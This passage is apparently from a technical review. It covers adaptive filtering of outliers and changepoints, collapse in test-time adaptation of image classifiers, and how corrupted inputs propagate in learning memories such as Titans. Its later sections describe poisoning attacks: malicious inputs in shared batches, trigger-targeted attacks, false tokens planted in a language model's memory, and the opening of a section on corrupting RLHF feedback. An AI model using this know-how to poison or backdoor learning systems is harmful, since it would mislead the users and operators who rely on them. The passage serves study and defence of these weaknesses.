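Shinohara and colleagues drew both the outliers and the new levels at changepoints uniformly from 0 to 100. Ordinary readings scattered around the current level with a variance of 100. Outliers and changepoints occurred at the same rate, and the researchers tested rates of 0.1, 1 and 5 percent in 1,000 runs of 105,000 steps, excluding the first 5,000 steps of each run from the score. At 1 percent, each run's 100,000 scored steps contain about 1,000 outliers and 1,000 changepoints.

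Their method, Bayesian and inverse Bayesian inference (BIB), adds a number β between 0 and 1 to the Kalman update:

K = P/(P + (1−β)R), m ← m + K(y − m), P ← PR/(P + (1−β)R).

With β = 0, this is a Kalman update without process noise. A positive β has the same effect as dividing P by 1−β before the update, so 1−β works as a forgetting factor. The method also raises R for later readings, so that the ratio of R to P after the update doesn't depend on β. The learner becomes less certain of both its estimate and its readings, so it doesn't commit to either explanation of the surprise.

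BIB computes β from one reading and applies it, if at all, to the next:

1. After each reading, it finds the β that would have made this reading least surprising after the update. This β is zero unless the prediction error exceeds one standard deviation of the prediction, √(P+R).
2. It stores this β as a candidate.
3. When the next reading arrives, it computes two updates, one with the stored β and R, the other with β = 0 and the original R.
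4. It keeps the update under which the new reading is more probable.

Suppose R is 100, the gain is 0.05, and a reading is 100 above the estimate. The estimate moves by 5, and BIB stores a candidate β of 0.994, which would erase nearly all of the old belief. BIB applies this β if the next reading is more than about 18 from the estimate. After a changepoint, the next reading is about 95 away, so the gain jumps to 0.90 and the error falls from 95 to 10. After an outlier, the next reading is about 5 away, so BIB discards the candidate and the gain stays close to 0.05.

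The simulation at a 1 percent event rate shows the same difference between changepoints and outliers. At the event itself, the applied β averaged 0.12 for both. One step later it was 0.58 after changepoints and 0.09 after outliers, and beyond ten steps it was back to about 0.03 for both. The candidates differed little, averaging about 0.9 after changepoints and 0.8 after outliers when BIB applied them. But BIB applied them after 66 percent of the changepoints and only 12 percent of the outliers. Most of the changepoints it missed were probably small jumps, because a third of jumps between two uniform draws from 0 to 100 are shorter than 18.

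### The Sage–Husa filter and its lag

One comparison method was the Sage–Husa filter, whose full rule for the process noise Q is

Q ← (1−α)Q + α(K²e² + P_new − P_old),

or zero if the result is negative. Here e is the prediction error, α is the adaptation rate, and the two values of P are those after the current and the previous update. Shinohara and colleagues gave the filter the true R and tried 51 values of α from 0 to 1.

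A surprise doesn't raise the filter's gain until the next reading, and the factor K² adds to this delay by shrinking the error's contribution to the new estimate of Q when the gain is low. At a gain of 0.05, an error of 100 contributes only 25 to the estimate, although a jump of that size is a squared change of 10,000. The gain has to rise before the estimate can reflect the size of the change. With α = ½, the gain is 0.05 at a jump of 100, then 0.15, 0.56 and 0.92 at the next three readings.

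The gain also rises after an outlier, to about 0.23 at the third correct reading, which lets more ordinary noise into the estimate. In the simulation, the gap between the gains after changepoints and after outliers was widest one step after the event for BIB, but four steps after it for Sage–Husa, even at α = 1.

A third method was given the true event rates and the noise variance, but not which event had occurred. The table shows the results of applying each method's equations, without noise, to an event 100 away, starting from a gain of 0.05. Each cell gives the remaining error at the event and after the next three readings.

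| Method | After a changepoint | After an outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Constant gain of 0.05 | 95, 90, 86, 81 | 5, 4.8, 4.5, 4.3 |
| Sage–Husa, α = ½ | 95, 81, 35, 3 | 5, 4.3, 3.4, 2.6 |
| BIB | 95, 10, 5, 4 | 5, 4.8, 4.5, 4.3 |
| Learner with true event rates of 1 percent | 50, 3, 1, 1 | 50, 3, 1, 1 |

### What the delay costs

Shinohara and colleagues summed the squared errors over each event and the next 100 steps, or up to the next event if that came sooner. No setting of the Sage–Husa filter beat BIB after both changepoints and outliers. The same was true of two simplified versions, one with a fixed β and one that forgets but never changes R. The learner with the true rates did better than BIB after changepoints but worse after outliers.

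Over all time steps, however, the learner with the true rates had a lower error than BIB at every event rate. BIB's small first step probably explains this, given the errors in the table. When changepoints and outliers are equally common, moving halfway gives a squared error of 2,500 at either type of event, while BIB's first step gives 9,025 at a changepoint and 25 at an outlier, or 4,525 on average. This extra average error adds up over events, so BIB's disadvantage grows with the event rate. At event rates of 0.1 and 1 percent, BIB still had a lower overall error than any setting of the Sage–Husa filter and the two simplified versions. At 5 percent, some settings of all three did better than BIB.

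BIB does not need the event rates, but it does need the noise variance R, and it received the true value. Shinohara and colleagues also tested only equal rates of changepoints and outliers, although the best first step depends on the ratio between them.

### How people adjust their learning rates

The learner with the true rates extends a 2010 model by Nassar and colleagues, in which the weight of an observation depends on the probability of a changepoint. Psychologists call this weight the learning rate, and it corresponds to the gain. Shinohara and colleagues cite the 2010 study among those showing that people adjust their learning to how often the environment changes, the probability of a changepoint and their own uncertainty.

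In a 2019 study, Nassar and colleagues used a prediction task with changepoints in some blocks and outliers in others. They reported that participants' learning rates rose with the size of the surprise in the changepoint blocks and fell with it in the outlier blocks. People therefore don't always learn faster from larger errors.

The equations of the learner with true rates produce the same pattern when only one type of event is possible. Take a gain of 0.05 for ordinary readings, R = 100 and an event rate of 1 percent:

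| Prediction error | Gain if only changepoints occur | Gain if only outliers occur |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 30 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 40 | 0.85 | 0.01 |

Separate blocks make the attribution problem much easier, because participants can learn which kind of surprise to expect. The 2019 result shows that people use this context, but not how they respond when both kinds occur in one sequence and look alike at first. Shinohara and colleagues say it is unknown whether people then postpone deciding which kind occurred, as BIB does, and they propose testing this with interleaved events.

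Piray and Daw studied a related distinction, between volatility (how much the level itself moves) and noise in the observations. Both make readings vary more, but the learning rate should rise with volatility and fall with noise. According to Shinohara and colleagues, Piray and Daw's 2021 model estimates the two jointly and adjusts the learning rate accordingly, and Piray and Daw's 2024 study found that people can infer them separately.

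A learner can use the relation between successive changes in the readings to separate noise from real changes. Suppose the level changes at each step by a random amount with variance Q, and the readings have noise variance R. The difference between successive readings then has variance Q + 2R, and two successive differences have covariance −R, because a reading that is too high by chance is usually followed by a lower one. With Q = 100 and R = 50, the variance is 200 and the covariance is −50. With Q = 0 and R = 100, the variance is also 200, but the covariance is −100. The best long-run gain is 0.73 in the first case and falls towards zero in the second. Because the differences are the same size on average in both cases, the learner needs enough readings to see how often they reverse.

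### A forgetting factor that ignores isolated errors

Engineers face the same three possibilities: the parameters changed, the noise increased, or a reading was false. Kovačević, Banjac and Kostić Kovačević (2016), in *Robust adaptive filtering using recursive weighted least squares*, combine three adaptive parts to deal with them. The first is a recursive least squares update in which errors beyond 1.5 standard deviations get less weight, following Huber's rule. The second is a running estimate s of the noise level, which also limits the effect of outliers. The third sets the forgetting factor from the last five prediction errors:

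Q = Σψ² / Σψ′, N = N_max/Q, λ = 1 − 1/N.

Q here measures how unusual recent errors are, not process noise. ψ is the error divided by s and clipped to between −1.5 and 1.5, and ψ′ is 1 when the error isn't clipped and 0 when it is. N is the effective memory, N_max is its value in calm periods, and λ has a lower limit.

Suppose N_max is 100 and ordinary errors have size s. One extreme error among the last five gives Q = (4 + 2.25)/4 = 1.56, so the memory falls to 64 readings however extreme the error is. With two, three and four extreme errors, it falls to 40, 23 and 10. With five, the denominator is zero and λ drops to its lower limit. Clipping therefore makes the memory depend mainly on how many recent errors are extreme, rather than on their size. If the rule averaged the squared errors without clipping, a single error 100 times the ordinary size would immediately cut the memory from 100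 readings to its minimum.

In their simulations, Kovačević and colleagues estimated the nine parameters of a filter, one of which changed over time. They added large disturbances to the readings at 1 percent of the steps, typically more than 50 times the size of the ordinary noise. They compared the full method with one that had a variable forgetting factor but no protection against outliers, and with one that limited outliers but never forgot. In results averaged over 30 runs, the unprotected method was very sensitive to the disturbances, and the method that never forgot tracked the changing parameter poorly. The full method tracked the parameter well despite the disturbances.

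They also changed the noise level during some runs. Because the rule divides the errors by s, a lasting increase in noise need not shorten the memory for long. They report little sensitivity to outliers at rates up to 15 percent and consider their noise model inadequate above 20 percent. However, the choice of five errors depends on the outlier rate, because they wanted the window to contain no more than one outlier on average. A window contains two or more outliers about once in a thousand steps at a rate of 1 percent, and once in six steps at 15 percent.

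### When outliers are larger than changes

Fukushima and colleagues set the speed of forgetting and the resistance to outliers together. For SRA, their rule of dropping updates longer than a threshold γ, they minimise an upper bound on the error, which gives the step size

ρ = β exp(−γ²/M²)/(2γ),

where M describes how widely ordinary updates spread, and β, unrelated to the β in BIB, gets smaller as outliers become more common. A learner that accepts larger updates should therefore take smaller steps. With β = 0.1 and M = 5, a threshold of 3 gives a step size of 0.0116, or an effective memory of 86 readings. Raising the threshold to 10 lowers the step size to 0.00009 and extends the memory to about 11,000 readings.

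They tested this on streams of 20,000 readings from two clusters centred on 0.5 and −0.5. Halfway through, the centres moved to 1 and −1, either at once or over 300 steps. One percent of the readings were outliers, drawn uniformly from −20 to 20. A threshold of 3 gave the lowest error of the five they tried. Unlike in the task of Shinohara and colleagues, a threshold could separate outliers from changes at the first reading, because the centres moved by only 0.5 while 85 percent of the outliers lay more than 3 from zero.

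SRA's mean squared error was 0.009 before the sudden change and 0.010 after it. The three other online learners had errors of about 0.5 before and 2.0 after. A learner that placed both centres at zero would have almost exactly these errors, since 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 and 1² + 1² = 2. The three learners had probably failed to separate the clusters, so this comparison is weak evidence of how well they handle outliers or follow changes.

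The streams with a gradual change give a better comparison. On these, the strongest competing method, an online version of the expectation–maximisation algorithm, had an error of 0.029 before the change and 0.315 after it, compared with 0.005 and 0.002 for SRA. But the competing method's error before the change was 0.515 in the other test, even though those readings come from the same distribution in both tests. The size of SRA's advantage therefore seems to depend heavily on how well the competing method was set up.

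Fukushima and colleagues also used a well-known series of 4,050 measurements taken while drilling a well. They kept its outliers, which many studies delete before looking for changes. Five people had marked the changepoints by hand; one marked 2 and another marked 17. SRA scored between 0.70 and 0.80 against the five sets of marks, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored higher than the other methods on every set, though in some cases by a small margin. On real data, such a score partly measures agreement with one person's idea of what counts as a change.

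### Separating the choices in BONE

SRA links forgetting and resistance to outliers in one formula. The BONE framework of Duran-Martin and colleagues instead treats them as separate choices. *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* describes a learner in this framework by five components:

- a measurement model, which states how probable a reading is given the parameters;
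- an auxiliary variable that describes the current regime, such as the number of steps since the last changepoint;
- a conditional prior, which states what the learner believes about the parameters for each value of that variable;
- an algorithm that computes the new belief from the prior and the reading;
- a rule for weighting the possible values of the auxiliary variable.

The conditional prior handles forgetting, such as a reset after a changepoint. The measurement model and the algorithm determine how much weight a single reading gets, so a designer can replace an ordinary likelihood with a robust one, such as WoLF's, and leave the forgetting rule almost unchanged. The weighting rule weights hypotheses about the regime, not readings.

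One experiment in the thesis makes such a replacement. Over 30 runs, learners had to follow a linear relationship that changed abruptly and had heavy-tailed noise. Both versions of the learner tracked the number of steps since the last changepoint. The version with the ordinary likelihood divided the data into too many segments because it treated extreme readings as changepoints.

### Waiting for a batch of readings

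Weighting readings robustly does not always prevent false changepoints. *Doubly Outlier-Robust Online Infinite Hidden Markov Model* studies a learner that keeps a set of regimes, each with its own parameters. At each step it can stay in the current regime, return to an old one or create a new one. A new regime starts with a wide prior, so an extreme reading is more probable under it than under any existing regime. The paper proves that a single outlier can therefore have unlimited influence on the learner's beliefs about regimes, even if WoLF weights limit its influence on the parameters.

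It solves this by allowing a change of regime only once per batch of B readings. The learner adds up the weighted evidence from the batch and assigns all its readings to the same regime. A single outlier adds little to this sum, and the other readings usually outweigh it. The learner can miss a real change until the next batch, so a larger B gives more protection against outliers but a longer delay.

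The main simulation had 2,500 readings, a relationship with 100 parameters and three recurring regimes. The regime had a 0.5 percent chance of changing at each step, and 1 percent of the readings were outliers between −600 and 600. The electricity data in the table are 31,912 hourly readings of demand from 2017 to 2020. Errors are root mean squared errors of one-step forecasts, averaged over 100 runs. The last three columns refer to regime changes in the simulation.

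| Method | Error, simulation | Error, electricity | Detections that were correct | Changes detected | Mean delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batches and WoLF weights | 46.1 | 0.47 | 96% | 99.6% | 3.4 |
| WoLF weights only | 103.8 | 0.63 | 53% | 34% | 0.0 |
| Neither | 101.7 | 0.57 | 55% | 36% | 0.2 |

WoLF weights alone did not improve the forecasts in either case. In the simulation, the learner found the correct number of regimes when it used batches, with a delay of about three readings, but created more than 30 false regimes without them.

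A method that could use the whole series had an error of only 2.9, partly because it assigned the outliers to regimes of their own, which an online learner cannot do in advance. If the score includes the outliers, they alone produce an error of about 35, even for a learner that knows the regimes perfectly, because nobody can predict a random draw between −600 and 600. Much of the 46.1 error would then be unavoidable.

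On the electricity data, the batched method found new regimes from March 2020, when the pandemic began, while the other two methods mostly stayed in one regime. A third dataset contained the imbalance between buy and sell orders for Microsoft shares. Automatic tuning selected B = 1 on this dataset, which switches batching off. Regimes can change within minutes in this market, and outliers were not the main problem, so waiting had no benefit. The three methods had almost equal errors, between 0.616 and 0.623. The right waiting time thus depends on the data, and the user must set it beforehand.

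### Random outliers and chosen ones

In all four simulations, outliers occurred at random, regardless of the learner's state. Several of the methods rely on this, because they treat repeated surprises as evidence of a real change.

BIB shows the problem most clearly. Suppose the estimate is correct, the gain is 0.05, and an attacker sends two readings in a row that are each 100 too high. The first moves the estimate by 5. The second is again far from the estimate, so BIB applies the stored β and the error rises to 90, compared with 9.75 at a constant gain of 0.05. One correct reading then reduces the error to about 11, but the attacker can send another pair later. The two false readings do not have to agree. BIB checks only whether the second one is also surprising, so a second reading 100 too low would cause a similar error in the other direction.

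When outliers occur at random in 1 percent of steps, only one outlier in a hundred directly follows another, so consecutive outliers have little effect on the average results. BIB's good scores after outliers are therefore evidence that it handles isolated false readings well, but they provide little evidence about consecutive ones.

The forgetting factor of Kovačević and colleagues has the same weakness with runs of five outliers. If 1 percent of readings are random outliers, the probability of five in a row is one in ten billion, but an attacker who controls the feedback for five steps can reduce the memory to its minimum whenever this is useful. With the batched method, an attacker can fill a whole batch with moderate false readings that agree with one another, so that the evidence supports a new regime as it would after a real change.

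Random outliers also tend to cancel out, as they do in the tests by Fukushima and colleagues, whereas an attacker can keep every false reading on the same side. When estimating a single level with false readings just below a threshold of 3, the estimate shifts by only 0.03 if 1 percent of readings are false, but by 0.33 if 10 percent are. The larger shift is two thirds of the change that SRA had to detect.

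In the simulations by Shinohara and by Kovačević and colleagues, the inputs carry information about every parameter throughout. Covariance windup cannot develop under these conditions, so neither test covers an outlier that arrives after a long period without informative input.

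## Experiments on neural networks that keep updating in use

In the simulations above, corrupted readings came from outside the learner. A neural network that adapts without labels (the correct answers) generates its own feedback, so each mistake can corrupt the feedback for the next update. This happens in test-time adaptation, where a trained network adjusts during use to inputs unlike its training data, such as photographs taken in fog.

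### How a network adapts without labels

Most methods start with the network's normalisation layers. These layers rescale each internal feature z to (z − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation in the training data. Fog changes the feature's mean and standard deviation, so the later layers receive values outside their usual range. Re-estimating μ and σ from the new inputs partly corrects this. A running average does so by exponential smoothing, as in the tank example, with each batch's statistics as the reading. Many methods set the forgetting factor λ to 0, so they use statistics from the current batch alone.

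Tent, which Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, call a foundation for later methods, also changes some of the network's parameters. After each batch, it adjusts the scale and shift of the normalisation layers by a gradient step that lowers the entropy of the predictions,

H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the probability the network gives to each class. Entropy is low when the network is confident. If it gives one class 60 percent and another 40 percent, H is 0.67, and at 70 and 30 percent it is 0.61. The step therefore favours whichever class is already ahead, even if that class is wrong. The lowest possible entropy is zero, and a network can reach it by assigning every image to the same class with certainty.

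The tank example shows why such errors can build up. Suppose the learner has no gauge and uses its own estimate, plus a constant bias of 1, as the reading. At λ = 0.95 the estimate then rises by 0.05 at every step, so it is 50 too high after 1,000 steps and keeps rising. If the readings came from a fixed reference with the same bias, the error would settle at 1.

### Collapse on long streams

Press and colleagues define collapse as accuracy falling below that of the same network without adaptation. To test for it, they built streams of 7.5 million images in which one kind of distortion gradually changes into another. They held each stream at one of three difficulty levels. The network was a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with 1,000 classes. The table gives its average accuracy in percent.

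| Method | Protection against collapse | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | not needed | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| New normalisation statistics only | no parameter updates | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | none | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | slow averaging, partial restoration | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | sample filtering | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | sample filtering, weight penalty | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
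| RDumb | sample filtering, full resets | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

Nobody attacked the networks in these experiments. Replacing the statistics at every batch was safe because an error in one batch did not carry over to the next. The collapses occurred in methods that also accumulated parameter changes.

ETA ignores inputs whose predictions have high entropy or resemble the average of earlier predictions. On the medium stream its accuracy still collapsed to 1.1 percent, because confidently wrong predictions pass the entropy filter. RDumb uses ETA's loss and restores all the original weights every 1,000 steps (64,000 images), so the resets alone raise accuracy from 1.1 to 38.9 percent. EATA instead adds a penalty for moving away from the original weights, which recovers nearly as much accuracy here. With a different architecture, a vision transformer, EATA reached 38.5 percent on the medium streams,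 compared with 42.0 percent for the unadapted network and 50.2 percent for RDumb.

CoTTA restores a random 0.1 percent of the weights to their original values at each step, so each weight is restored once every 1,000 steps on average, as often as under RDumb. But at any moment, about 61 percent of the weights have gone more than 500 steps without restoration, so a restored weight rejoins a network that has mostly drifted. This may explain part of the difference in accuracy. However, CoTTA also uses a different loss and a learning rate 40 times as high, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how the weights are restored.

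Earlier tests were too short to show much of this. On a stream a tenth as long, ETA was 43.8 percent accurate, compared with 18.0 percent for the unadapted network, and showed no sign of collapse.

### Slow teachers and frozen teachers

CoTTA belongs to a family of methods that use two copies of the network. The student learns from the teacher's predictions, and the teacher's weights follow the student's slowly:

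teacher ← β × teacher + (1−β) × student.

β is a forgetting factor for weights. At the usual value of 0.999, the original weights contribute less than 0.005 percent to the teacher after 10,000 steps. The teacher then consists almost entirely of past students, including their errors.

Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, tested what happens when β is 1, so the teacher never changes. They first used CoTTA's loss without its other protections. On a standard sequence of distorted images, accuracy was 27.3 percent with the slow teacher and 28.8 percent with the frozen one. When they repeated the sequence 20 times, accuracy fell to 7.9 percent with the slow teacher and rose to 31.3 percent with the frozen one. Like the biased but fixed reference in the tank, the frozen teacher still makes mistakes, but they do not get worse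 as the student changes.

A larger β only delays the problem. At β = 0.9999, CoTTA did better than it did with a frozen teacher over 20 repetitions, but much worse over 100.

Sójka and colleagues also retested older methods on five long benchmarks, including the gradual stream from Press and colleagues' benchmark. The table shows accuracies in percent.

| Method | Gradual stream, batches of 64 | Average of five, batches of 64 | Average of five, batches of 10 |
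|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 16.8 | 36.4 | 36.4 |
| New normalisation statistics only | 27.3 | 46.4 | 42.1 |
| Tent | 1.2 | 17.4 | 14.5 |
| CoTTA | 8.3 | 42.7 | 16.9 |
| CoTTA, frozen teacher | 26.3 | 45.1 | 42.1 |
| AdaContrast | 2.4 | 38.2 | 26.0 |
| AdaContrast, frozen teacher | 23.6 | 50.4 | 48.8 |
| PeTTA | 13.4 | 46.6 | 46.3 |
| EATA | 36.3 | 50.5 | 47.6 |
| RDumb | 37.0 | 53.3 | 46.2 |

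Four methods fell at least one percentage point below the unadapted network in 21 of 40 tests with slow teachers, but in three with frozen teachers. Freezing the teacher therefore prevents most collapses, but it doesn't always produce a good learner. On the gradual stream with batches of 64, all four methods with frozen teachers did worse than just recomputing the normalisation statistics. RDumb, the reset method from 2023, had the highest average in that setting, while AdaContrast with a frozen teacher led with batches of 10.

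A frozen teacher also limits useful adaptation. Over the 20 repetitions of the standard image sequence, the complete CoTTA method reached 52.8 percent with its slow teacher and 35.4 percent with a frozen one. The slow teacher may not be safe there either, because with every repetition the adapted network misclassified more of the images that the original network had classified correctly.

Results for PeTTA, which adjusts how fast the teacher changes, depend heavily on the comparison. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) found PeTTA better than periodic resets at every reset frequency it tested, but it applied the resets to a different adaptation method, RoTTA, rather than to ETA's loss. In the 2026 retest, PeTTA beat RDumb by 83.7 to 81.1 percent with batches of 64 on one benchmark, a long stream of small distorted images, but it collapsed on the gradual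 stream.

### Malicious inputs in a shared batch

An attacker can exploit the same updates. Many services process inputs from several users in one batch, and normalisation makes each prediction depend on the other inputs in the batch. Suppose 10 of 200 inputs have a feature value 20 standard deviations above the usual mean. The batch mean rises by one usual standard deviation, and the batch's standard deviation σ becomes about 4.5 times as large, so the later layers receive much more similar values for ordinary inputs. A running average would only spread the same total shift over later batches.

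In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) tested such attacks on six adaptation methods, using batches of 200 images. In one test, the attacker tried to make the network give one unaltered image a chosen wrong label. On distorted photographs, 10 malicious images were enough in at least 92.8 percent of trials for every method. On small images from a ten-class dataset, 40 malicious images were enough in at least 82.9 percent of trials. In another test, the attacker tried to harm all other users at once, and 20 malicious photographs per batch raised the error rate under Tent from 45 to 75 percent.

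Attacks on a single image can also be hard to notice. In one experiment with small images, the attacker succeeded in more than 75 percent of trials, while accuracy on other users' images fell by only about 2 percentage points.

Wu and colleagues found that two defences helped. They started from networks trained to resist altered images, and they mixed the fixed statistics from training with those of the batch. With both defences, attacks using 20 malicious photographs succeeded only about 20 percent of the time, but Wu and colleagues warn that attacks using more may still succeed.

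The experiment gave the attacker a lot of information, including the network's current parameters and the other users' images. The results therefore show how far one batch can mislead the network, but not how easily an outside user could do it.

### Poisoning with less information

In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker only the original network and the answers to its own queries. The attacker could not see other users' images and had to act while the network was adapting. Under these limits, a modified version of the attack by Wu and colleagues raised Tent's error on small distorted images from 19.7 to only 26.0 percent.

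Attacks designed for the new setting did more damage. When the attacker spread the malicious batches evenly over time, the most harmful attack raised the error to 73.9 percent under Tent and from 18.0 to 45.2 percent under EATA, both above the 43.8 percent of a network that never adapts. The error rose only from 16.5 to 18.3 percent under CoTTA and from 16.4 to 19.1 percent under ROID, which keeps mixing the original weights back in. Concentrating the malicious batches in a short period usually made the attacks only slightly more effective.

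On a larger set of distorted photographs, the attack raised Tent's error from 63.5 to 78.0 percent. The unadapted network's error was 82.1 percent, so adaptation reduced error there even under attack.

Su and colleagues then added defences one at a time to plain entropy minimisation, again on small images. They used one attack that produces uncertain predictions and one that produces confident wrong ones. The table gives the error rates on other users' images.

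| Defences added to entropy minimisation | Attack with uncertain predictions | Attack with confident predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9 | 54.1 |
| Rejection of uncertain inputs | 35.9 | 46.2 |
| The same, plus altered copies of each input | 20.1 | 24.0 |
| The same, plus a slowly averaged teacher | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| The same, plus random restoration of weights | 20.3 | 20.4 |

Rejecting uncertain inputs works well against the first attack but much less well against the second, whose inputs pass the filter. A rejection threshold has the same weakness against outliers just inside it. The altered copies help more against high-confidence attacks, because the network must give consistent predictions for different versions of an image.

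CoTTA's good results here are consistent with its collapse on long streams. Its slowly averaged teacher changes little during a short attack, which protects the network, but over a long enough stream the teacher absorbs the student's errors. Su and colleagues used streams of standard length, so their tests provide little evidence about much longer attacks. Full resets on RDumb's schedule would remove poisoned parameters within 1,000 steps, although an attacker could start again after each reset.

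EATA's result also shows the limits of a weight penalty. Suppose a parameter starts at 0, a penalty pulls it back with strength c times its displacement, and malicious inputs push it with a constant force g. The parameter settles at g/c. Its drift is therefore bounded if g is bounded, but it can still be large when c is small, and increasing c also slows adaptation to real changes.

More recent work considers a wider range of targets. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) considers an attacker who wants the network to misclassify only inputs that carry a hidden trigger. The attacker tries to keep predictions for other inputs looking normal, so an operator who monitors average accuracy could miss the attack. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) extends test-time poisoning to federated systems, in which many clients adapt a model to their own data.

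### The Titans memory update

Some language models contain a memory that learns while they process text. In Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), *Titans*, this memory is a small neural network M whose weights change with the tokens, the words or word fragments, that the model reads. From each token the model computes a key k and a value v, and the memory learns to return v when it receives k. Its loss is

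ℓ = ‖M(k) − v‖².

The gradient of this loss serves as the measure of surprise. It is large when the memory's answer is far from the new value. Each token then changes the memory in two steps:

S ← ηS − θ∇ℓ

M ← (1−α)M + S.

Here θ is the step size, S is a momentum term that carries earlier gradients forward, and η sets how quickly those gradients fade. The gate α controls forgetting, so 1−α is a forgetting factor. The model computes θ, η and α from the current token, using rules it learned in training.

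A simplified case shows what a misleading statement does. Suppose the memory is a single number, the correct value for a key is 0, and one false token gives it as 1. Let θ be 0.05, η 0.9 and α 0.01, and let the later tokens concern unrelated keys. The table shows how far the stored value is from the correct value.

| Tokens since the false one, counting it | Error with momentum | Error without momentum |
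|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 25 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| 300 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The false token moves the memory by only 0.1 at first. Momentum then keeps pushing the memory in the same direction, and the error peaks at 0.78 after 25 tokens, when most of the momentum has faded. After that, the forgetting gate reduces the error by about 1 percent per token.

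A misleading passage does more harm when it repeats the claim. Five false tokens in a row would move the memory to about 2.6 times the false value, because accumulated momentum carries it past that value and the unrelated text that follows does not correct it. A trained model can limit this effect by lowering η when the subject changes.

A token with the right value can repair the damage. If one arrives just after the peak of 0.78 in the table, the error falls to about 0.05 by the 50th token, compared with 0.67 without the correction. But a false token can displace a correct entry by the same mechanism. The gradient also grows in proportion to the error in this example, so a single token's influence on the update is unbounded.

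The forgetting gate cannot remove false entries faster than true ones unless something in the text distinguishes them. Behrouz and colleagues report that Titans can handle more than 2 million tokens of context. Keeping a fact over that distance with a constant gate would require an α of about 0.0000005 or less. A false entry that later text does not correct would then take at least about 1.4 million tokens to lose half its strength.

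### Tests of surprise-driven memory

Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) rebuilt the system in *Titans Revisited* because its original description lacked code and several design details. In their film recommendation test, adding the memory to an attention-only version raised a ranking score from 0.34 to 0.44, while BERT4Rec, an established method, scored 0.45. The memory also helped slightly in predicting missing words, but splitting the text into short chunks reduced accuracy.

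Di Nepi and colleagues then froze the rest of the model and kept training only the memory on new text. After 50 passes through the data, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and with further training it slowly declined. They suggest that the frozen parts, which compute the keys and values, no longer matched the changing memory. In a system like this, both misleading and useful passages might have little effect. Their models were small, so larger ones may behave differently.

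The retraction of another system's results raises doubts about the surprise signal itself. SR-TTT stored tokens with unusually high surprise in a separate cache, and its first version was reported to improve the retrieval of a short code hidden in a long text by 20 and 23 percentage points. In *SR-TTT Does Not Learn Retrieval* (2026), Swamynathan retracts these results. An indexing error had let the models copy answers that were already in their input, and the cache had access to later text. After the corrections, neither the original model nor the versions with a cache reproduced any code in 2,250 trials.

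In the correction, storage also depended on where the code appeared. The cache contained 0 to 1 percent of the code's tokens when the code was a tenth of the way through the text, and 49 to 66 percent when it was halfway through the longer texts. At the beginning the memory has learned almost nothing, so every token is surprising and the code does not stand out. The cache could therefore miss a correct statement near the start and store a false one from the middle.

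Storage was not the only obstacle, because the models reproduced no code in full even when Swamynathan forced every code into the cache. They got at most 17.4 percent of the digits right, compared with 10 percent by chance. The experiments used a model of 15.8 million parameters and a single training run, so they do not rule out better designs. Swamynathan considers it plausible that Titans has a similar bias towards later text, but did not measure it.

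### Replay and stored statements

Other systems store examples and train on them again later, which is called replay. This protects old knowledge, but it also repeats any false example until the system removes it from the store. Forgetting in the network's weights doesn't help while the example remains, because replay trains the error back in.

*Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition* (Mouchon, 2026) combined replay with a surprise gate. A simple classifier learned 1,000 classes in 50 successive tasks, using features from a fixed image encoder. Its final accuracy on the oldest classes was 65.8 percent without replay and 83.5 percent when it replayed examples from all tasks. In a separate run, replaying only the last five tasks reduced accuracy to 41.2 percent. Discarding old examples quickly would therefore remove false ones sooner, but the classifier would also lose much of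 what it had learned correctly.

Storing only surprising examples halved the size of the store without a measurable loss of accuracy. With corrupted data, selecting examples this way could raise the share of false ones in the store. For example, if 1 percent of inputs are false and all of those are surprising, storing half of all inputs would produce a store that is 2 percent false.

When a user describes an unfamiliar object or corrects a fact, Mouchon's second system saves the statement and later instructs the language model to trust it over the model's own knowledge. This lets one sentence correct a mistake, such as a wrong altitude for a landmark. After moving its recent memories to long-term storage, the system recalled 99.2 percent of fifty facts that users had taught it. These tests used genuine data, but the instruction would apply equally to a false statement.

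## Experiments on language models fine-tuned with corrupted feedback

An operator can delete a false statement from a store of saved sentences, but removing it is much harder once training has built it into a language model's weights. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, describe how providers periodically fine-tune their models on ratings from ordinary users as well as paid annotators. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which feedback reaches the weights in three steps:

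1. People compare two answers to the same prompt, or rate a single answer up or down.
2. The provider fits a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. In the usual Bradley–Terry model, answer A beats answer B with probability 1/(1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).
3. The provider trains the language model, called the policy, to produce answers with high scores, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The reference is usually the version before the update.

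Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. KTO, a related method, uses up or down votes on single answers. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) distinguishes offline RLHF, which uses an existing set of comparisons, from online RLHF, in which the policy learns from people's reactions as they arrive. Periodic fine-tuning on user ratings lies between the two, because each round uses a fixed set but the next set contains ratings of the updated model's answers.

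### What plays the part of forgetting

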